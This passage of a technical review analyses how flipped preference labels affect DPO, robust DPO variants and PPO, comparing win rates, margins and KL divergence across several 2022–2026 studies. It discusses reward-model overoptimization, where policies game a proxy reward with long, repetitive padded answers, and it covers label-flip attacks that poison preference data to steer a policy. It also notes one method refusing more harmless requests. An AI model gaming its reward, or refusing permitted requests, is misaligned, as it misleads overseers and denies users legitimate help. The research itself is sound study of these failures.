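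The sizes of the differences fit the predictions less well. The spread of the scores shows that nearly every review scored close to 0 or 1, so the average reward is roughly the share of positive reviews. At β = 0.1, DPO's odds of writing a positive review should be about 26 times cDPO's. The actual odds were about 7 to 1 for DPO and 5 to 1 for cDPO, a ratio of 1.5. The policies may not have reached their targets in 1,000 steps, or may have memorized some of the flipped labels, since they saw many pairs more than once.

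DPO's result was also unstable. Its reward fell from 0.93 at step 200 to 0.72 at step 400, below both cDPO and IPO, before recovering to 0.88. The published standard deviations measure variation between reviews, not between training runs, so they don't show whether DPO's lead of 0.05 over cDPO would hold in a second run. rDPO's lead over DPO is more reliable because it was at least 0.06 at all five checkpoints.

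rDPO may have won partly because it pushes harder. When training starts, every margin is zero and the standard loss has a gradient weight of 0.5. At a rate of 0.4, the weight is 0.1 for cDPO and 2.5 for rDPO.

This test didn't penalize a policy for moving too far from the reference policy. A policy that ended every review with the same enthusiastic sentence could score 0.99, and the researchers didn't report KL divergence. They sampled from the policies at several temperatures, and rDPO kept its lead. But a policy that had moved very far toward positive reviews would also keep its lead, since only a high temperature would bring back negative ones.

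Some evidence suggests that rDPO also learned a better ranking. Chowdhury and colleagues report that a policy's accuracy on clean comparisons correlated strongly with its average reward. Shrinking every margin by the same factor would not change accuracy, so the flipped labels seem to have made some rankings worse as well as shrinking the margins.

### Smoothing with PPO

In the same experiment, smoothing raised PPO's average reward. Chowdhury and colleagues trained reward models on the flipped labels for 1,000 steps, then ran PPO for one pass over the training set. The average reward was 0.78 with the standard loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the noise correction, compared with 0.99 for PPO on clean labels.

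The predicted order of margins fits the gain from the correction but not the gain from smoothing. A smoothed reward model should have a margin of 0.08 instead of 0.41, so at a fixed KL coefficient its policy should have been the worst of the three.

One possible explanation is that the size of the margin didn't matter much in the PPO runs. The researchers left most PPO settings at the defaults of TRL, a training library. TRL's PPO trainer could adjust the KL coefficient to keep the divergence near a target. If it did so here, it would have canceled any uniform shrinkage of the margins, leaving only differences in how well the reward models ranked reviews.

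Smoothing could have improved that ranking by limiting memorization. The reward models were also trained for 1.6 passes over data in which 40% of the labels were wrong. Smoothing at 0.4 stops the margin on a memorized label at 0.41, while the standard loss lets it keep growing. DPO would benefit in the same way, but the smaller margins would also apply directly to its policy. Publishing the reward models' accuracy on clean pairs, or the KL divergence of the PPO policies, would have helped test these explanations.

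The difference could also be due to chance, because the results give a single figure for each method and PPO runs can vary considerably.

### Dialogue without added flips

Chowdhury and colleagues also trained policies on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data, this time without adding any flips. For rDPO, they tried assumed flip rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best ranking accuracy on part of the test set. They used the same rate for cDPO. A language model then compared the policies' answers with those annotators had chosen in the dataset. The table shows the percentage improvement in win rate over the starting model.

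| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| rDPO | 24.3% | 51.2% |

The order again matches the predicted order of margins for both models. Llama 2 13B judged GPT-2's outputs, and GPT-4 judged Llama 2's.

It isn't clear whether rDPO won by correcting mistakes in the labels. For a pair where 70% of labels favor one answer, the margin that minimizes the loss is 0.66 under cDPO, 0.85 under DPO and 1.10 under rDPO. On that pair, cDPO at β = 0.1 has the same target policy as DPO at β = 0.128, and rDPO at β = 0.1 has the same target policy as DPO at β = 0.077. The table may therefore show only that a β somewhat below 0.1 suits this dataset.

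Running DPO at several values of β would have tested this. The researchers searched over rDPO's flip rate but kept β at 0.1 for every method, although they note that their error bound depends on β and that β needs proper tuning. Kruzhilov's experiments showed that the choice of β can change win rates considerably.

### Safety training with up to 30% flips

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, compared more recent methods on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators chose the safer of two answers. Their own method, CompassDPO, changes the DPO loss in two ways:

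- It partly reverses labels that the policy strongly contradicts. Each such pair gets its own smoothing rate, and the average rate over a batch can't exceed 0.3. This begins after the first 30% of training, because early margins are unreliable.
- It softly caps the largest losses in each batch, which reduces the influence of those pairs without removing them.

Liu and colleagues flipped a fixed share of the training labels and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small model with no earlier safety training, for one pass over the data. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4.1 mini judged the policy's answer safer than the dataset's chosen answer. The last two columns give the share of answers that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe.

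| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe, no flips | Unsafe, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 45.3% | 42.2% | 61.7% | 68.8% |
| cDPO | 45.3% | 42.7% | 60.3% | 71.3% |
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| rDPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO was the best method at every flip rate, but it had most of its advantage before any labels were flipped. It led DPO by 15.7 points in win rate without added flips and by 13.3 points at a 30% flip rate. Its win rate fell by 4.8 points, twice as much as DPO's. CompassDPO looked slightly more resistant to noise when measured by the share of unsafe answers, which rose by 9 points, compared with 12 under DPO.

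Before training, the model had a win rate of 40.2% and gave unsafe answers 73.3% of the time. DPO improved little on those figures, so the flips had little to undo, and its small decline doesn't show that it resists noise well. All the methods used a β of 0.1 and a very low learning rate, and DPO may have needed more training.

On three larger models, the corrected loss (rDPO) did much better than the smoothed loss (cDPO) even though no labels had been flipped. With Llama 3 8B, the win rate was 59.5% for cDPO, 69.2% for DPO and 82.1% for rDPO. The order was the same for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The original labels may contain enough errors to make a correction worthwhile, or rDPO's larger margins may have made up for a β that was too high.

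Dr. DPO, the strongest of the older methods, also fits the second explanation. It's designed to protect against unreliable pairs by giving less weight to those with high losses. At the setting used here, its loss is minus the logarithm of the average of σ(z) over a batch, where z is the margin in favor of the recorded winner. Like the sigmoid loss, it keeps decreasing as the margin grows whenever most labels favor one answer, so it has no finite target for the margin.

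CompassDPO also reduces the influence of labels that keep the margin from growing. Suppose training halves the weight of every label that contradicts the model's current preference. For any pair, this adds log 2, or 0.69, to the margin that minimizes the loss. In the running example, where 72.8% of the noisy labels favor A, the margin rises from 0.99 to 1.68. It would rise by the same amount if the labels favoring B reflected honest disagreement, so a larger margin doesn't prove that the method has found errors.

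On Llama 3.2 3B, CompassDPO refused more harmless but difficult requests than DPO did, though fewer than Dr. DPO. Stronger optimization could also explain this side effect, since a policy that moves further toward refusing harmful requests may well refuse harmless ones too.

The tuning also favored CompassDPO. Liu and colleagues chose its main settings by testing different values on Pythia-2.8B with the same test set, while the other methods kept the settings recommended in their original papers. The main results don't include repeated training runs for each method or any KL divergences.

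### Policies that beat training on clean labels

An experiment in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives some further evidence about how robust methods achieve their results. The paper's method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight w, equal to one minus that pair's flip rate in the mixture likelihood. A label with w = 1 counts as it would in DPO, one with w = ½ has no effect, and one with w = 0 counts as the opposite preference.

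Luo and colleagues estimate the weights during training. A penalty keeps w at exactly 1 when the policy agrees with a label or contradicts it only mildly, and stronger contradictions lower w. The method first divides all the margins by a measure of their spread, because otherwise it would lower the weights of more and more labels as the margins grew. In the language-model runs, the settings didn't allow labels to be fully reversed, and the most suspect labels kept a weight of about 0.54, at which they had almost no effect.

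They compared RW-DPO with PLC-DPO, a method from Cho and colleagues (2026). PLC-DPO uses the margin to estimate the probability that each label is correct, flipped or a tie, then mixes the corresponding losses.

The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained for two passes on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with three random seeds per flip rate. All methods used β = 0.01, and rDPO and cDPO also used the true flip rate. A separate reward model compared each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained with DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means equal quality. The last column shows how often the policy's implicit rewards ranked clean test pairs correctly.

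| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | Ranking accuracy, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 66.9% |
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 65.3% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 61.2% |

At every flip rate, cDPO did worse than DPO and rDPO did better, as expected from the order of their margins. DPO's largest drop was about 7 points, when the flip rate rose from 20% to 30%. That is much less than the 30 points that Gao, Alon and Metzler reported for an increase of the same size, although the tasks and judges differ.

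The DPO results fit the theory of shrunken margins well. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered the policy's win rate by 15.5 points but its ranking accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 66.7% to 65.3%. The small drop in accuracy is consistent with Im and Li's theorem that rankings can survive many flips when training stops after a limited number of steps.

A rough calculation suggests that flipping labels had a similar effect to shortening training. While margins are close to zero, a flip rate of ε multiplies the average gradient from each pair by 1 − 2ε. Two passes with 10% flips are therefore roughly equivalent to 1.6 passes with clean labels. Clean-label DPO had a win rate of 37.8% after one pass and 50% after two. A straight line through these points predicts 45%, 40% and 35% for two passes with 10%, 20% and 30% flips, close to the actual 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5%. However, the line overestimates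 win rates for the one-pass runs. With 30% flips, it predicts 30%, but DPO scored 26.4%.

After one pass, cDPO, DPO and rDPO were almost tied, with average win rates on flipped labels of 29.3%, 30.0% and 30.4%. The theory explains this, since the gradients of the three losses differ only in size when all margins are zero. An optimizer such as AdamW largely removes that difference, so the methods separate only after the margins have grown.

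Even when given the true flip rate, rDPO fell from 49.4% at 10% flips to 40.0% at 30%. Its loss has the right minimum with unlimited data. But according to Chowdhury and colleagues, 30% flips multiply the number of comparisons it needs by about six, so two passes over fewer than 20,000 pairs may not have been enough.

### Noise resistance or stronger optimization

A method can beat DPO on flipped labels by giving wrong labels less influence and so learning a more accurate ranking, or by keeping the same ranking and moving the policy further from the reference model. For example, flipping 30% of labels multiplies small margins by 0.4. Multiplying every margin by 2.5 would undo this without identifying any wrong labels, and so would lowering β from 0.1 to 0.04, given enough training. An engineer who only needs stronger optimization therefore doesn't need a new loss.

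Several results from Luo and colleagues suggest stronger optimization. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both beat DPO trained on the original labels, even when 30% of their own training labels were flipped. A method that only undid the added flips, and did so perfectly, would score 50% against that baseline. Any gain above 50% must come from correcting errors already in UltraFeedback or from something unrelated to label errors.

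After one pass with no added flips, RW-DPO had a win rate of 48.8% and DPO had 37.8%. After two passes, DPO had 50.0% and RW-DPO had 52.8%, so most of RW-DPO's lead disappeared once DPO had trained for longer. The one-pass RW-DPO runs used a setting that treated labels as unreliable more readily. In the one-pass runs, flipping 30% of the labels lowered RW-DPO's win rate by 17 points and DPO's by 11.

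Ranking accuracy is even harder to reconcile with noise resistance. With 30% flips, the two methods with the highest win rates had the lowest accuracy, while cDPO had the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate. As the flip rate rose from zero to 30%, RW-DPO's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 61.2%, almost three times DPO's decline, while its win rate rose slightly. If RW-DPO owed its win rate to ignoring wrong labels, its accuracy on clean pairs should have fallen less than DPO's. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is the most direct evidence here of what the policies learned from the labels, though it's an imperfect guide to the answers they write.

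Luo and colleagues had flipped the labels themselves, so they could also check where each correction fell. About 30% of PLC-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs when 30% of pairs were flipped, and about 10% when 10% were, as would be expected if the correction were spread at random. PLC-DPO still matched RW-DPO's win rate, so it apparently didn't need to target the flipped pairs. However, the researchers calculated its corrections from the final model, which may have already learned some of the flipped labels, so the corrections could have been better targeted earlier in training.

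RW-DPO's corrections were more selective. It reduced the weight of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the clean ones. Half of the labels it down-weighted were flipped when the flip rate was 30%, but only a quarter were when the rate was 10%.

No method can reliably detect every flipped label from one label per pair, because an unpopular choice on a close pair looks exactly like a flip. Luo and colleagues prove that even if the true margin m is known, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^m), which is 12% for a margin of 2 and 30% for a margin of 0.85.

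The steady win rates of RW-DPO and PLC-DPO after two passes are the strongest evidence that both methods resist noise. A method that increased every margin by a fixed factor should still get worse as the flip rate rises. However, both methods rescale the margins they use to judge labels, so they may optimize harder when noise makes the margins smaller. The win rate could also level off once a policy has moved far enough. The published win rates can't rule out either possibility.

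None of the three papers settles the question for language models. Their main comparisons use one β for all the DPO-type methods, and the results don't include the policies' KL divergence. Trying several values of β for each method and comparing policies at equal KL would show how much of each method's advantage comes from moving further from the reference policy.

### Separating direction from scale in simulations

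Luo and colleagues separate the two effects in simulations. They assume that each margin is a weighted sum of a comparison's features, so they can compare the vector of fitted weights with the true one. If the fitted vector points in the wrong direction, some rankings will be wrong. If it points in the right direction but is too short, every margin has shrunk by the same factor, and a lower β would fix the policy.

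The table shows their results for two kinds of flips. In the random case, 10–40% of labels flip regardless of the features. In the other case, 5–10% flip, but only on clear comparisons with a true margin of at least 3.5. The relative error is the distance between the fitted and true vectors, divided by the length of the true one, so it includes errors in both direction and length. The angle measures only the error in direction.

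| Method | Relative error, random flips | Angle, random flips | Angle, flips on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.632 | 21.9° | 8.6° |
| rDPO | 0.406 | 21.9° | 8.4° |
| Mixture with one flip rate | 0.385 | 21.4° | 5.3° |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 21.7° | 5.3° |
| DPO, clean labels | 0.162 | 8.6° | 4.5° |

With random flips, the corrections restored the vector's length but hardly changed its direction. All the methods, including DPO, were about 22° off. Luo and colleagues explain that the simulation's symmetric features make random flips shorten the DPO vector without turning it. The remaining error in direction comes from too little information in the labels. In this setting, DPO with a lower β would do nearly as well as the robust losses.

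Smoothing made the length less accurate, as the theory predicts. The average relative error under random flips was 0.67 for cDPO and 0.63 for DPO.

When the flips were on clear comparisons, however, RW-DPO and the mixture reduced the error in direction from 8.6° to 5.3°, close to the 4.5° achieved with clean labels. Lowering β can't reduce this error, because it changes only the length. rDPO barely improved on DPO. Unlike the mixture, it doesn't give less weight to labels that conflict strongly with the model's predictions, and a good model's predictions conflict most strongly with flips on clear pairs. RW-DPO treated 95% of these flips as unreliable, but only 0.8% of the clean labels.

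Label flips that depend on a feature can also change the vector's direction. In another simulation, labels were more likely to flip when an irrelevant feature was high, and the features had skewed distributions. Averaged over flip rates of 10–40%, the angular error was 33.9° for DPO and only slightly lower, at 32.4°, for RW-DPO. At a flip rate of 40%, every method's error exceeded 58°.

These simulations give the robust methods better conditions than most engineers have, because the model has the right form and Luo and colleagues tuned every method on comparisons with clean labels. On the language model, RW-DPO found fewer than a third of the flips. Those flips were random, and in the simulations with random flips the robust losses mainly corrected the scale.

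## Reward gained at a given distance from the reference model

A policy trained on noisy labels can earn less true reward because it stayed closer to the reference model or because it moved in a worse direction. Win rates at the same β don't distinguish these causes, but a plot of true reward against KL divergence from the reference model does. The plot requires the true reward of thousands of new answers at every stage of training, which would cost too much to collect from people.

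### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a large reward model as a substitute for human judgment. The design works as follows:

1. The large "gold" reward model scores pairs of answers, and these scores decide which answer each label favors. Researchers can add noise at this point.
2. They fit a smaller proxy reward model to the labels.
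3. They train a policy on the proxy's scores, or use the proxy to choose among sampled answers.
4. The gold model scores the resulting answers.

The proxy's score usually keeps rising with KL, while the gold score rises, peaks and may then fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to the gold score:

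gold reward gained = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL.

The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy and of its training set. The same formula fit the win rates of DPO-type policies with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so small changes in the constants can move the peak considerably. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.3, gold reward reaches its peak of 3.1 at a KL of 106 nats. Lowering a to 0.9 moves the peak to 55 nats and reduces its height to 2.2.

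### How lower scale and estimation error would look

The normal model used earlier shows what each effect of noise would do to such a plot. As before, c is the scale of the fitted reward, v is the variance of its errors and s is the standard deviation of the true rewards. Eliminating β from the formulas for the gain and the KL gives

true reward gained = ρ × s × √(2 KL), where ρ = cs / √(c²s² + v).

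ρ is the correlation between fitted and true rewards among the reference model's answers to a prompt. A lower scale doesn't change ρ, so the policy stays on the same curve. Estimation error lowers ρ, which lowers the whole curve. The table uses s = 1.

| Fitted reward | β | KL (nats) | True reward gained | Gain with no error at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
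| Half scale | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half scale | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half scale, error variance 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Half scale, error variance 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 2.83 |

Halving β fully compensates for the half-scale reward. With estimation error, halving β also brings the gain back to 2, but the policy has to move twice as far from the reference model to get there. In practice, the gain eventually declines with distance, which the normal model leaves out, so the policy may pass the peak of its curve before the gain reaches 2.

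The final KL on its own is a poor measure of shrinkage, because errors in the learned reward can replace the spread that shrinkage removes. With half the scale and an error variance of 0.75, the policy would finish at 2 nats, the same KL as the policy trained on the true reward, but with half the gain.

Flipped labels also compress large margins more than small ones, which no single β can undo. This compression may barely show on this kind of plot. Suppose again that half the prompts have a true margin of 1 and half a true margin of 4, with two equally likely answers to each. With clean labels and β = 0.5, the policy gains 1.190 at an average KL of 0.51 nats. With unlimited labels at a flip rate of 0.2, the policy reaches the same KL at a β of about 0.26 and gains 1.186. When the clean-label β is 2, the shortfall at the same KL is only 1.3%. A clearly lower curve would therefore suggest estimation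 error, at least when the fitted rewards keep the right order.

Lowering β also makes existing errors matter more. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) derives error bounds that grow as β falls. For one of its training schemes, halving β at least doubles both terms of the bound. These are worst-case bounds for a simplified network, but the trend matches that of the normal model.

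### Flipped gold labels and the KL penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, added label flips to the gold-reward design. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the main proxy 44 million. They trained the proxies for five passes on pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, using either the gold model's labels or the same labels with 25% reversed.

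Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of labels because human annotators often disagree about that much, but a flip rate of about 15% is enough to produce 25% disagreement. Flipping 25% of labels corresponds to 62.5% agreement, which is heavy noise but within the 60–75% range they quote from earlier work.

The gold model's labels imply no finite margin. With 25% of them flipped, every pair considered alone has a margin of 1.10, no matter how far apart the gold scores are. The noise should therefore have reduced the scale of the rewards considerably.

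Label noise also seems to have made the direction of the learned reward worse. The clearest evidence is from best-of-n sampling, where n sets the KL distance from the reference model and the reward scale has no effect. Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt, a KL distance of about 8.4 nats. They found overoptimization hard to observe in this range with clean labels, so they used flipped labels in some experiments to make it easier to see.

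Differences between reward models are also evidence that flipped labels add error as well as shrinking rewards. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on identical data with different random seeds. The variance between the five scores for an answer started much higher with flipped labels than with clean ones, whereas shrinkage alone would have lowered it. This variance probably understates the added error, since all five models trained on the same wrong labels and could have learned the same mistakes.

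They then tried three ways of combining the five scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. With the average, the PPO penalty that gave the best final gold score rose from 0.01 with clean labels to 0.1 with flipped ones. Shrinkage alone would have lowered the best penalty, so estimation error must have mattered more in this case. However, the researchers tried only a few penalty values, so the tenfold rise is approximate.

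With a single reward model trained on flipped labels, a penalty of 0.2 was needed to keep the gold score from falling late in training, and it made the policy perform significantly worse. The two cautious combinations prevented the fall with a penalty of 0.01 and no notable loss in performance. A larger penalty stops the policy earlier on a poor curve of gold score against distance from the reference model, whereas discounting answers on which the five models disagree can produce a better curve.

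The results don't show convincingly that these ensembles remove more error when labels are noisier. In best-of-n sampling, they improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones, but a percentage gain can grow simply because the baseline is lower. When Coste and colleagues compared answers prompt by prompt, the variance-penalized ensemble beat single reward models 57.2% of the time with clean labels and 58.2% with flipped ones, a difference within the spread across models.

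Answer length may explain part of the bad direction. Some PPO policies trained on a single reward model wrote very long, repetitive answers. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, one policy named it and then repeatedly called it a major hub. Wu found that flipped labels made rewards depend more on length, so padding could account for more of the KL of a policy trained on such rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length changed the curve of win rate against KL but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

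### How reward grows with the number of comparisons

If estimation error is the part that a smaller β can't fix, more labels should help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, derives how much. It assumes normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation s, M comparisons, a KL budget of K nats, and a share p of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For any policy,

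true reward gained ≤ s × √( 2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) ).

The KL budget limits the reward gained to s√(2K), which is the curve for an error-free reward. The number of comparisons also limits it. M comparisons include at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so a policy can't do better on average than picking the best of those 2pM. If rewards are normally distributed, the expected reward of that best answer grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

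If one answer in a thousand is relevant, 300,000 comparisons support moving the policy up to 6.4 nats from the reference model. With ten times as many comparisons, this limit rises to 8.7 nats and the largest possible gain rises from 3.6 to 4.2 standard deviations. Moving the policy past the limit can't help and may hurt.

The same upper limit holds for noiseless labels and for labels with Bradley-Terry noise. The paper also proves that a gain of the same order can be achieved by comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers and scoring each answer by its share of wins. With this method, noise reduces the gain by an amount that shrinks to zero as the data grow.

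However, the proof's bound is too loose to estimate how much reward is lost to noise in a dataset of realistic size. If the noise scale equals the standard deviation of the rewards, the bound on this loss at 300,000 comparisons is more than 30,000 standard deviations. The actual loss can only be measured by experiment.

In the paper's experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters scored answers from a 4-billion-parameter reference model. It compared 300 separate pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts, or 300,000 pairs in total. For the noisy version, the researchers drew each label from the Bradley-Terry probability implied by the gold scores, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one pass and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each.

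They optimized against each proxy using best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. They also tried reweighting the sampled answers by an exponential of the proxy's score, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. For both methods, they varied the optimization strength and recorded the peak gold reward. They then fitted a straight line in √(log M) to the peaks for ten dataset sizes. The table shows R², the share of the variation that the line explains.

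| Proxy | Labels | Best-of-n | Exponential reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | Noiseless | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | Noiseless | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The square-root-logarithmic trend still held with noisy labels, though the fit was looser. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Growth in proportion to log M is harder to rule out because it fitted very slightly better for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels, though the difference was not statistically significant.

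Taking the peak over all optimization strengths removes the effect of reward scale. If noise had only halved every score, the peak would have occurred at a different strength but had the same height. The experiment therefore isolates estimation error. But R² describes only the shape of the trend. Each row has its own intercept and slope, so noise could have lowered every peak substantially without changing R².

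Noise at a rate of 33.6% was also less harmful than one might expect, because Bradley-Terry noise falls mostly on pairs with close gold scores. A pair whose gold scores differ by 3 keeps its correct label 95% of the time, compared with 75% in the experiments of Coste and colleagues.

The datasets with more comparisons also had more prompts. The smallest had 600 comparisons from two prompts and the largest had 300,000 from 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the wider range of prompts. Collecting more votes on the same prompts won't necessarily produce the same curve.

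### How much KL one coefficient permits

A KL budget set from the data is useful only if an engineer can hit it, and β alone doesn't determine the KL. In the normal model, the KL equals the variance of the fitted rewards divided by 2β². At β = 0.1, rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5 give a KL of 12.5 nats, a standard deviation of 1 gives 50 and a standard deviation of 2 gives 200.

An engineer can reach a chosen budget K by setting β to the standard deviation of the fitted rewards divided by √(2K). For the budget of 6.4 nats above, β is 0.28 when the standard deviation is 1 and 0.14 when it is 0.5. The standard deviation includes the spread due to errors, so the engineer can measure it from the reward model's scores without knowing the flip rate.

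Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the KL coefficient and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. A larger coefficient stopped the policy's progress earlier, much as ending the run early would have. Shrunken rewards act like a larger coefficient, so the same should apply to them. The researchers warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. In their setting, a KL penalty also widened the gap between the proxy score and the gold score.

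Later sweeps were less orderly. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) varied the KL coefficient for PPO and for their own method on summarization and dialogue, using a 1-billion-parameter policy. The final reward model score did not rise steadily with the final KL, which they attribute to considerable noise in training. They plotted the score from the reward model used in training, so the plot can't reveal overoptimization. Their version of PPO rescaled its estimates of how much better each choice was than expected, as the TRL library does by default.

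Policy size also matters. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports that the largest of three policies, with 6.9 billion parameters, trained stably under a KL penalty and kept a small KL divergence from the reference model. When a bonus for randomness replaced the KL penalty, the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies moved steadily away from the reference model without immediate collapse, while the 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimized severely at a similar KL divergence. Each configuration ran only once, so chance could explain some of this irregular pattern.

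The reward model and the starting policy also change how a run responds to the penalty. Coste and colleagues had to double the PPO steps for their largest proxies because policies improved more slowly on them. In *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023), training worked across a wider range of KL coefficients when it started from an instruction-tuned model. However, *SuperHF* judged drift by how similar the policy's answers were to one another, not by KL.

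### A missing experiment

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to vary the flip rate with β fixed and rewards unnormalized, and report the policy's final KL from the reference model. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether label noise raises the effective KL coefficient.

Coste and colleagues came closest to measuring how label noise changes the reward gained at a given KL from the reference model. They ran PPO with 0%, 25% and 35% of labels flipped and a KL penalty of 0.01. But they show the final KL only on the axes of their graphs, and they don't state whether they normalized the rewards. They also estimated KL as half the average squared log-ratio, which overstates large divergences. If they applied this formula to whole answers, as they write it, and the log-ratio is normally distributed, a true KL of K nats would appear as K + K²/2, so 16 nats would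 appear as 144.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports a KL divergence for DPO policies trained on flipped labels, using preference data from Reddit. Its main measure compares a policy with one trained on clean labels, over fixed lists of candidate answers. A policy that barely moved from the reference model and one that moved far in the wrong direction could be equally distant from the clean-label policy. An attacker also chose which labels to flip to steer the policy toward a target, so the damage would differ from that of random mistakes.

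Researchers could easily run the missing experiment with a gold reward model. They would draw labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that every pair has a finite true margin, and then flip a further share of them at random. With no estimation error and mostly small margins, the normal model predicts that flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would reduce the final KL to about 64%, 36% and 16% of its clean-label value. Estimation error would make the fall smaller. The researchers could then lower β at each flip rate until the KL matched that of the clean-label policy. Any large remaining shortfall in gold reward would come from estimation error.
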